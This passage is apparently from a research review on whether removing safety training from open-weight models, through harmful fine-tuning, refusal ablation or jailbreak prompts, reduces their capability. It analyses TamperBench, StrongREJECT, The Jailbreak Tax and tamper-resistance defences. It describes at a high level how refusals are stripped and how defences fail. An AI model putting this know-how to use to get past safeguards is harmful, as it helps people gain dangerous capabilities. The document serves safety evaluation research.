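Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by the share of harmful biology requests it answers. They call the increase in this product after removal the safety gap. The original Llama 3.1-405B got 85% of the questions right and answered 3% of the requests, for a product of about 0.03. After training on harmful examples, its accuracy was still 85% but it answered 80% of the requests, which raised the product to 0.68, a safety gap of about 0.65. For the 1B model, the product rose from 0.01 to 0.33, a gap of 0.32. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models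 grow.

The multiplication assumes that a model answers harmful requests as accurately as harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models are less capable of answering dangerous questions, the product may overstate the danger. Suppose the fine-tuned 405B model accepts 80% of harmful requests and gets 85% of the WMDP questions right, but gives correct written answers to only 70% of the harmful requests it accepts. The product would then be 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 instead of 0.68.

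The product leaves out response quality, although the toolkit measures it. This omission matters most for small models, where quality fell furthest. Llama 3.1-8B scores 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, after training on harmful examples, but it kept only about three quarters of its original quality rating. Scaling the product down by the same proportion would lower it to about 0.40, though this is a rough adjustment because the rating concerns trivia.

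Guessing also inflates the product. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew no biology but answered every request would score about 0.25, not far below the fine-tuned 1B model's 0.33. The product is more useful for comparing versions of the same model than for measuring danger in absolute terms.

### Willingness and ability in jailbroken models

In 2024, before the toolkit came out, Souly and colleagues reported that a model can become more willing and less able at the same time. In the same paper, which introduced StrongREJECT, they compared automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

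"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" also reports two experiments that tested whether 37 jailbreaks themselves made answers worse. When a model sometimes refuses, a low StrongREJECT score can reflect either a refusal or a poor answer. The first experiment therefore used Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral fine-tuned to remove its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any change in its score had to come from a change in its ability to answer. The second experiment applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that did most to stop ordinary models from refusing tended to cause the largest drops in performance, measured by Dolphin's StrongREJECT scores and GPT-4o's accuracy.

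This finding concerns jailbreaks, which change the request and, unlike fine-tuning, leave the model's weights alone. Some jailbreaks translate the request into a rare language or put it in code, and a model may do worse simply because the request is harder to read. The effect also seems to depend on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

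Dombrowski and colleagues cite the 2024 result as consistent with their own, but it does little to support their finding about quality. If anything, Dolphin is weak evidence against that finding. Souly and colleagues included Dolphin in their human study because it often gave high-quality answers to harmful requests, although they did not compare it with the original Mixtral.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers to compare jailbreak prompts with fine-tuning. They made Llama 3.1 70B refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions and then tried to undo the refusals. Some jailbreaks that rewrote the question removed most of the model's accuracy in arithmetic, while fine-tuning largely preserved it. The arithmetic test required written reasoning, so the fine-tuning result is evidence against a large hidden loss. But the fine-tuning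 data contained correct answers from the same subject, which may have helped preserve the model's accuracy. Training on harmful requests would not include such answers in arithmetic.

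## The view that the cost depends on how the training is done

A third group of researchers doubts that removing safety training always reduces capability by the same amount. How harmful the model becomes and how much ability it keeps both vary with the training examples, how strongly the training changes the model, and when it stops. On this view, the 2023 experiments and the Safety Gap Toolkit don't contradict each other, because each covers only a few of the many possible results.

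The main evidence for this view is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues first released in February 2026 and presented that August at KDD, a data-mining conference. Most earlier researchers tested one or a few ways of training, but Hossain and colleagues searched through many to find how harmful a model could become without losing much capability.

### How the search worked

The tests covered 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Sixteen were ordinary releases, of which eight were base models (fresh from pretraining) and eight were post-trained (trained further to act as assistants). The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

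Each model went through nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on benign text. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it answers, without changing its weights.

For each pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning, software tried 40 training configurations, using earlier results to decide what to try next. It looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues then threw out every configuration that lowered MMLU-Pro by more than 10% of the model's original score, and reported the most harmful one left. If H(c) is the StrongREJECT score after configuration c, and L(c) is the relative loss on MMLU-Pro, the reported result is

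maximum of H(c), subject to L(c) ≤ 0.10

The search finds how harmful a model can get within a fixed allowance. Because the software didn't minimize capability loss, the results don't show the smallest loss possible.

Hossain and colleagues argue that without the utility constraint, a search can select models that rarely refuse but are too damaged to help anyone do harm. Those models' high scores would exaggerate the risk.

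### What the search found within the limit

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one kind of tampering while staying within the limit. Averaged over the models, scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, and full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81) were almost equal. Fine-tuning on benign text also made models more harmful, with very little loss of ability.

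StrongREJECT combines refusals with the quality of the answers, and Hossain and colleagues report the parts separately. Across the malicious kinds of tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of requests. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave its answers an average of 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, or about 0.96 and 0.94 after conversion to a 0 to 1 scale. The formula then gives

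0.90 × (0.96 + 0.94) / 2 ≈ 0.85

which matches the reported average. Most of the gap between 0.85 and a perfect score therefore comes from leftover refusals, and the answers themselves were close to the top of the scale. That is some evidence against a large hidden loss in writing. But the StrongREJECT prompts are easy, and an answer can be convincing and wrong.

Two facts qualify the 0.74 figure. Some models were already fairly harmful before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before and at most 0.90 after. The scores also depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller grader trained to imitate the original kind, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

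### What happens when the limit is loosened

Raising the allowed loss from 10% to 20% produced more harmful models, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. For those two, some of the most harmful configurations were evidently just outside the 10% limit.

With no limit, some models lost most of their capability. Under full fine-tuning, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% for the original model. Blind guessing scores about 10%, so the model lost 41 of the 49 points it had above guessing. Under LoRA, however, Qwen3-8B reached 0.81 on StrongREJECT while keeping at least nine tenths of its MMLU-Pro score. Either result alone would be misleading about how much capability Qwen3-8B loses when its refusals are removed.

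Hossain and colleagues also compared changes in harm and ability across 48 pairings of six models with eight kinds of tampering. MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10% in 28 of them, so at least some of these results failed the constraint. The rank correlation between the change in MMLU-Pro and the change in StrongREJECT was −0.39. Models that became more harmful tended to lose more ability, but with many exceptions. If the same increase in harmfulness always came with the same loss of ability, the correlation would be much closer to −1.

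### The same training at three strengths

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *Token Buncher*, a paper about a defence. They fully fine-tuned three models on the same harmful examples at three strengths, and measured ability with GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The second column gives the share of answers to the StrongREJECT prompts that an automated classifier judged unsafe. All figures are percentages.

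| Model and training | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, original | 9.3 | 81.0 | 65.4 | 44.9 |
| gentle | 32.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| medium | 65.2 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 38.0 |
| strong | 64.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, original | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| gentle | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| medium | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| strong | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
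| Ministral-8B, original | 20.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| gentle | 69.0 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| medium | 64.9 | 70.4 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
| strong | 70.9 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 38.0 |

The trade-off is clearest in the 7B Qwen model. After gentle training, its scores were about the same, but only 30% of its answers were unsafe. Medium training more than doubled that share and cut its arithmetic score by well over half.

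Feng and colleagues call this a strict trade-off for this kind of training, but that description fits the two Qwen models better than Ministral. Gentle training already made 69% of Ministral's answers unsafe, and its GSM8K score rose slightly. Stronger training made its answers almost no more unsafe but did a lot of damage to its capability. The strongest training used on the Qwen models made Ministral collapse, so Feng and colleagues gave Ministral a milder version.

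Only two of these nine runs would count as successful under TamperBench's rule: the gentle runs on Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost 0.3% of its MMLU-Pro score, and on Ministral, which lost 9.3%. The gentle run on the 3B model narrowly fails, with a 10.8% loss. The rule would therefore accept the gentle run on the 7B model, which left it fairly safe, and reject the two runs that made it much more harmful.

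Feng and colleagues also rewrote WMDP questions as openly malicious requests, so a correct answer requires both compliance and knowledge. The original 7B model scored 15% on them. Its score rose to 30% after gentle training and 52% after medium training, but fell to 12% after strong training. The strongly trained model gave unsafe answers more often than any other version of the 7B model, but it did worst on hard questions.

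These are single runs used as baselines for another kind of training, so Feng and colleagues had little reason to look for settings that preserve ability. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) and *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also say that earlier removal methods often degraded the model. Both groups were presenting new methods, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the old ones.

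### Differences between models

The outcome also depends on the model. Hossain and colleagues compared base models with post-trained models of the same family and size, using the same searches and 10% limit. The table gives each model's StrongREJECT score, as graded by the smaller grader and averaged across the malicious kinds of tampering.

| Family and size | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
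| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The post-trained Llama models were all more harmful than their base versions, and the post-trained Qwen models were all less harmful. GPT-4o-mini's scores show the same split.

The separate scores for refusal and quality help explain why the post-trained model scored lower than the base model for Qwen3-4B but not for Llama. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for the base model, and its answers were slightly less specific and less convincing. Applying the StrongREJECT formula to these numbers suggests that refusals account for about two thirds of the gap between the two models. At 8B, the two Llama models refused equally often, and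 the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. At 1B, the post-trained model refused less (12% against 20%) and gave more specific answers. Hossain and colleagues think that Llama's instruction tuning survived the tampering and made the harmful answers more detailed.

If that's right, the Llama result reflects what the models could do beforehand more than how much capability they lost when their safety training was removed. A base model that is bad at answering questions will score poorly on StrongREJECT even if it never refuses. The Qwen result might mean that some post-training makes models lose more capability when their refusals are removed, but Hossain and colleagues don't know how Alibaba did its safety training, and they describe the differences in worst-case harm as modest.

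Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller searches on two larger models. Under LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on StrongREJECT, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version. A second kind of tampering took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as the 8B model's 0.89. The larger models reached these scores with fewer configurations and training examples than the main LoRA experiments used, so they were at least as easy to make harmful. The researchers discuss only the harm scores for these runs, so it is unclear how much ability the larger models lost.

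### Defended models

A defence could help by making refusals harder to remove or by making their removal damage the model. Most of the defended models in TamperBench showed neither effect. Only one of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly resisted tampering. It used TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, and its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

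But the TAR model was already badly damaged. Before any tampering it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. The utility constraint doesn't count this damage, because it measures the drop from the defended model's own score. Someone who tampers with the TAR model can lower its score by at most 1.8 points, but even if they fully remove its safety training, they are left with a much weaker model than the ordinary Llama.

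Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8B models and attacked the resulting 21 models as well. None of them withstood all the attacks while keeping its abilities. Two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to under 10%, and those models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT after malicious tampering.

The defence probably wasn't to blame for the CTRL result, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's special method, produced a model that scored 3%. The data mixed ordinary instructions with safety examples, and the people doing the training wanted to keep the model useful. Evidently, even experts can ruin a model by fine-tuning it without adjusting the settings to suit it.

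The strength of the attack mattered here too. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, every tuned defence they tried still ended at 0.82 or higher. In February they named Triplet as a leading defence, but in the August version of their paper it scored 0.85 under malicious tampering, the same as no defence.

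### Following a model through training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the training fixed and measured models at 21 points along the way, whereas a search gives only each run's final result. They applied each of six defences to four models and trained every defended model at three strengths, for 72 runs in all. They measured harm with StrongREJECT's grader and ability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

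All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.37 on average. What happened to their ability varied a lot, even at the same training strength:

- Llama 2-7B with one defence went from 0.01 to 0.39 on harm, and its ability rose from 0.45 to 0.54.
- Zephyr-7B, another open-weight chat model, went from 0.03 to 0.52 on harm with a different defence, and its ability fell from 0.57 to 0.50.
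- Qwen3-8B with a third defence peaked at 0.36 on harm and then fell back to 0.24. Its ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, roughly the level of guessing.

The Qwen run shows why the stopping point matters. Further training lowered the model's scores on every measure, including harmfulness, because useless answers score low on StrongREJECT. However, some of these defences are designed to damage a model if someone tampers with it, so the losses may reflect the defences more than fine-tuning in general. Zloczower and colleagues also did each run only once.

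That last limitation is serious. They describe earlier work in which Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated published tests of two defences with a different random seed, training program, schedule, prompt format or set of examples. Such changes overturned the original conclusions. A random seed only sets things like the order of the examples and isn't a choice about how to remove refusals. If it can change the result, a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for any of the three views.

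Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, found more stability. They also follow models through training, but they avoid a cut-off such as TamperBench's 10%. At each step t they compute

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

and take the area under the resulting curve. Safety here is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. A model that stays safe by becoming useless scores badly. TAR came last of eleven models for this reason, at 0.145, while the best model scored 0.358.

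Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the rankings changed little across four sets of training data. Changing one training setting on Llama 3.1 8B moved its score only from 0.314 to 0.292. They conclude that the score mostly reflects the model rather than the details of training.

This is fair evidence against the idea that everything depends on the settings, but it is limited. A change of 0.022 is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, yet it would be enough to move Llama 3.1 8B from fifth place to sixth. The study did not vary the strength of the training, which made the biggest difference in Feng and colleagues' results. It also measured whether models regain hazardous knowledge, and refusals could respond differently to the settings.

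### The best achievable cost and the typical cost

A search like TamperBench's shows that fine-tuning can remove safety training with little loss of capability. If one configuration out of 40 makes a model harmful and lowers its MMLU-Pro score by 8%, the smallest achievable loss is 8% or less, however badly the other 39 turned out. A longer search might find a smaller loss.

The typical cost is what a person would pay if they picked reasonable-looking settings and trained once. It depends on how common the good configurations are, and the best result says very little about that. Suppose only 5% of configurations meet the constraint and make the model harmful. The chance that 40 random tries include at least one of them is

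1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

So the search would succeed 87% of the time, while a person who trained once would succeed only 5% of the time. TamperBench would still report the model as easy to strip of its safety training.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model's average score across the malicious kinds of tampering indicates how much searching an attacker might need. The average is a poor guide to this because nearly every score in it is already the best of up to 40 attempts. It shows whether many kinds of tampering can work, but a beginner could still fail at all of them.

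The smallest achievable capability loss is also a little less certain than it looks. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, so a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the constraint allows a drop of 5.9 points. For the TAR model, the margin is about 3 points and the allowed drop is 1.8 points, or ten questions. The margins for a drop may be smaller when both versions answer the same questions. Still, a search for the most harmful configuration within the limit will sometimes select one that met the limit by chance. MMLU-Pro is also only one test, and a model can stay within the limit on it and still have lost other capabilities.

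Public accounts of the research tend to blur the two costs. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about TamperBench, describes safety protections that people can strip away "with alarming ease". The study supports the claim that a determined person with some computing power can remove the protections from any of these models and keep most of the ability. It didn't measure how easily someone without the skill or patience to run a search could do the same.

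The relevant estimate of capability loss depends on who is using it. A developer about to publish a model's weights should care most about the smallest loss anyone can achieve, because one person who finds a good configuration can share the finished model with people who could never have made it. People who think removing safety training causes almost no capability loss can accept that the loss depends on how the training is done without changing their advice to developers.

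The typical capability loss matters more to a company that adapts a model for its own use and doesn't want to break it, and to anyone estimating how much damage unskilled users could do on their own. It also matters to a developer that removes the safety training from its own model to test for dangerous abilities, since a single run with untuned settings could produce something like the 18% version of Qwen3-8B.

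Hossain and colleagues could roughly estimate the typical capability loss from results they already have, because each search produced up to 40 trained models and they reported only the best. The first few models in each search would be the most useful, since the software chose their settings with few or no earlier results to guide it. The share of those models that met the constraint would show how often an untuned attempt leaves a model both harmful and capable.

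## What the tests can and cannot detect

People who think a model loses almost no capability when its safety training is removed rely on benchmark scores that barely change. A stable score may mean the model lost nothing, but a loss can also go undetected if the scoring method credits answers the model could no longer write, the test has too few questions to detect a small drop, or the test doesn't cover the lost ability.

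### Scoring a model by its first token

Many multiple-choice tests use the model's token probabilities instead of a written answer. The software shows the model a question with options A to D, compares only the probabilities the model gives those four letters as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this method, first-token scoring, as efficient and simple to implement. Dombrowski and colleagues used first-token scoring for the knowledge half of their toolkit and rated written answers separately.

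First-token scoring can credit a model that no longer writes coherent answers. Suppose fine-tuning has damaged a model so badly that 93% of the time it would start its reply with a stray word and then write nonsense. It gives the letter C a probability of 4%, and A, B and D 1% each. The software records C because it is the most probable of the four letters. If C is correct, this model earns the same mark as one that gives C a probability of 97%. The mark shows that some of the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that anyone could get it by asking the model.

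The method also makes the opposite mistake. If a reply begins "A possible answer could be C", the software may read the first word as a vote for option A. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that first-token choices often differ from what the model goes on to write, in part because chat models like to open with a word such as "Sure", or refuse. The mismatch was especially bad in models with heavy fine-tuning on conversations or safety data. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives MMLU scores for four models of that period under both methods:

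| Model | First token (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2-13B-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.2 | 53.6 |

For three of the four, the choice of method changes the score by 7 to 21 points, which is many times larger than any MMLU drop in Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

First-token scoring tends to underrate models like the original, which can distort a before-and-after comparison. Fine-tuning that changes how the model opens its replies could raise its score without making it more capable, and that gain could offset a real loss of capability.

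Hossain and colleagues had models write out their MMLU-Pro answers and searched the text for a letter, so a model that can't write fails the test. One Llama model, after training with the CTRL defence, kept repeating the answer to a worked example from the prompt, and without worked examples it sometimes produced a single word over and over. It scored about 8%. Searching for a letter can miss a correct answer in the wrong format, so they also had a language model regrade the answers. The two methods agreed 98.4% of the time, which suggests that the search rarely missed correct answers because of their format.

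### Incoherent answers and automated judges

Written answers need a judge, and judges are often bad at recognising a broken model. The clearest case is the single-letter replies found by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who gave each fine-tuned model 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the replies. In the versions of two Qwen models that did best on school science questions, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 27% to 49% (4B) and from 7% to 36% (8B). A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered one request with "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply unsafe. StrongREJECT is less prone to this mistake, but a low score on it can mean either a refusal or a broken answer.

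Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case the old and small GPT-2, predicts a text, and it is usually high for gibberish. Versions of the 4B Qwen model with higher perplexity also tended to get worse harm ratings. However, perplexity doesn't detect fluent answers that are wrong. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of refusals in AI agents, counts refusals only among coherent outputs and treats the refusal rate as meaningless if more than a quarter of the outputs are degenerate. Either check would be easy to add to an experiment on safety removal.

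Even when the answers are coherent, safety results can depend on the judge and the prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a second judge that only records whether the model complied. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions as training went on. An 8B Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored as safer than the original on one collection of prompts and less safe on another.

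### How small a loss a test can register

A test with perfect scoring still has a limited number of questions. Hossain and colleagues used 560 from MMLU-Pro, on which the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45%. The standard error of that score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points, so the 95% margin is about 4.1 points either way. The utility constraint allows this model to drop 4.5 points, so the uncertainty in a single score is nearly as large as the drop they are trying to police.

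If the original and fine-tuned models answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.0 points and the margin of error 5.8, more than the constraint allows. A model with no true loss would fail the constraint about one time in fifteen, and one with a true loss of seven points would pass about one time in five.

Giving both versions the same questions helps a lot, because the many questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Only the questions where the result changed matter. Call b the number that the model got right before and wrong after, c the number that went the other way, and n the total. Then

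standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, on a 560-question test, fine-tuning makes a model miss 40 questions it used to get right and get 15 right that it used to miss. Its score drops by 25 questions, or 4.5 points. The standard error is 1.3 points, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6. We could be confident that the model got worse, by somewhere between 2 and 7 points. If the model had instead lost 110 questions and gained 85, the drop would still be 4.5 points, but the margin would be 4.9, so the drop could be due to chance. A table that lists only the scores doesn't let the reader tell these cases apart.

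Detecting small losses takes far more questions. If a tenth of the answers change, measuring a drop to within one point takes about 3,800 questions that both versions answer. With separate sets of questions at this level of accuracy, it would take about 19,000 for each version. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) puts the standard error of a single benchmark score at 0.7 to 3.9 points and treats changes of one or two points after refusal removal as noise. A paper that reports no change on a test of a few hundred questions has usually ruled out a large loss, but not one of two or three points.

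### Variation between training runs

The analysis above treats the fine-tuned model as fixed. Repeating the training produces a slightly different model, and adding test questions doesn't measure how much the two models differ.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much refusals vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on harmless general instructions, repeating every run five times with only the random seed changed, and gave each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings produced one model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%. The seed may not account for the whole gap, because generating the answers also involves some randomness. When they tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score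 also varied, generally more than the original model's did.

These results are for harmfulness, so they don't show how much benchmark accuracy varies from run to run. Accuracy could vary less than harmfulness does, but most of the experiments described so far trained each version only once, so they can't show whether it does. Finding out would require training each version several times and reporting the spread, which is expensive.

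Fraser and colleagues ran a control in which they fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. It ended up much less harmful than versions trained on answers written by people, which suggests that the content of those answers weakened the refusals, rather than further training in itself. Capability researchers could use the same control to help show whether a model writes worse after fine-tuning because of the content of the training data or because of any change to its weights.

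### Whether MMLU-Pro can stand in for other tests

Hossain and colleagues use only MMLU-Pro for the utility constraint, although their software supports a whole range of ability tests. They justify this with their 48 pairings of models and kinds of tampering. In the 28 where MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, four other tests usually fell by at least 10% as well, in 79% to 89% of cases:

- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions
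- MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates conversations
- Minerva-Math, a set of mathematics problems
- LiveBench-Coding, which has the model write code

The 79–89% figure is good evidence that a model that fails MMLU-Pro has usually lost other abilities too. But the utility constraint excludes those models, so the reported results come only from models that passed. Interpreting those results requires knowing how often models that pass MMLU-Pro also keep their scores on the other tests, which the figure doesn't measure.

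Suppose, for illustration, that scores on another test fell in 24 of the 28 pairings where MMLU-Pro scores fell, or 86%. If they also fell in 2 of the 20 pairings where MMLU-Pro scores held steady, a steady MMLU-Pro score would be a good sign that a model had kept the ability the other test measures. If they fell in 15 of those 20, a model with a steady MMLU-Pro score would probably have lost that ability. The published range fits both cases equally well. Hossain and colleagues have the data for all 48 pairings, so they could settle this by publishing how often scores on the other tests fell when MMLU-Pro scores did not.

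Changes in MMLU-Pro scores had reported rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with changes in five other tests: MT-Bench, Minerva-Math, LiveBench-Coding, WMDP and MBPP (a set of simple programming tasks). The changes are related, but only loosely. Squaring the correlations shows that MMLU-Pro accounts for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in how changes rank on the other tests. IFEval and MT-Bench had a much stronger correlation of 0.92.

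One test, LAB-Bench, had no correlation with MMLU-Pro. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research skills, such as designing laboratory protocols, which are among the abilities that people worry about most in a model without refusals. ProtocolQA, where gpt-oss dropped four points after OpenAI removed its refusals, originally comes from LAB-Bench. Small models may be so weak at this work that their scores are mostly noise and wouldn't correlate with anything. Either way, a steady MMLU-Pro score is weak evidence of a model's laboratory skills. Hossain and colleagues say that combining several tests is the most robust choice.

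Harder tests may also show losses that easier ones miss. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed refusals from four models by ablation and tested them on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a very hard set of reasoning tasks. All but two of the scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. In the Safety Gap Toolkit, ablation barely affected the quality of answers to trivia questions. The two studies used different models, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so part of the contrast could be chance. Still, if ablation can impair hard reasoning while leaving trivia answers intact, good trivia answers are poor evidence that a model has kept its reasoning ability.

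### *The Jailbreak Tax*

Most capability tests use harmless questions, and researchers assume that the model would do as well on harmful ones. Nikolić and colleagues set out to check this assumption in April 2025. Checking it directly is hard because judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes an expert, and there is usually no version of the model without refusals to compare with.

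They avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless subjects that have known answers. They tested Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and harder problems from MATH. In some experiments they used a system prompt to make the model refuse the subject, and in others they fine-tuned it to refuse. The 70B model then refused 99.6% of the arithmetic problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after the fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's own safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to sound criminal. They also reworded the problems to be about things like unicorns and magic potions, to check whether strange wording alone would confuse the model.

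They then tried to get answers with seven kinds of prompt attack and with fine-tuning, and calculated

jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the model's score before refusal training. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers after the attack, so leftover refusals don't count as mistakes. The original 70B model solved 93.9% of the arithmetic problems. A tax of 92%, the largest reported, would reduce that score to about 7.5%.

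Other prompt attacks reduced capability by almost nothing, and how often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The wrong answers could also look convincing. In one word problem where the correct answer was 20, a jailbroken model wrote a detailed solution but made a mistake in a middle step and got 7. A judge that rated answers on how specific and fluent they were might well have given this one a high score.

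Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in both subjects. The comparison is cleaner than most because the baseline is a model that had never learned to refuse these questions. Nikolić and colleagues also checked that teaching a model to refuse had not reduced its accuracy in other subjects. An 8B model scored 83.6% on 1,425 questions about social science and the humanities before it learned to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% afterwards.

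But their fine-tuning used correct answers from the refused subject, which may have repaired some of the damage. The refusals were also new and narrow, so they may have been easier to undo cleanly than a company's safety training. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can bring back a refused ability almost intact, but it's weak evidence about what usually happens. A better test would remove the refusals with examples that contain no mathematics and then test mathematics. Feng and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and one of their models lost more than half of its arithmetic score.

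In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic followed up on the prompt attacks by measuring how much each test depends on reasoning. They compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it could think first. Thinking added 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on WMDP's biology questions. Averaged over models and jailbreaks, accuracy fell by a relative 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. They call this link between reasoning and loss suggestive, because they used only five tests. Nikolić and colleagues had found no sign that harder mathematics suffered more. If the link also holds for fine-tuning, then WMDP, which many studies of safety removal use, is among the worst tests for detecting damaged reasoning.

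### Why long tasks may reveal more

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web and checking their own results. A small loss of reliability at each step can add up to a large loss over the whole task. If a task has 50 steps, every step has to succeed, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰:

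0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61
0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a model's success rate per step falls from 99% to 98%, it fails 64% of tasks that require 50 correct steps in a row, instead of 39%. On a benchmark of 560 short questions, nobody would notice the same one-point drop because the margin of error is about 1.4 points.

Real tasks are more complicated than this calculation assumes. Agents can spot a mistake and go back, so each mistake does less harm, though a damaged model may also be worse at spotting them. Errors also tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands a task at the start will get many later steps wrong. The calculation shows why long tasks could be more sensitive, but it doesn't estimate how much more sensitive they are.

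Zhu and colleagues have preliminary evidence of a larger effect. They gave 30 open-ended biology research tasks to a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6, so refusals were not a factor. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, ranging from 1.7% for the mildest to 75.6% for the worst. On single questions, the same model lost 8–15%. But the study tested prompt attacks, not fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues also cite AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of agents, which found little loss from jailbreaking but tested only one method.

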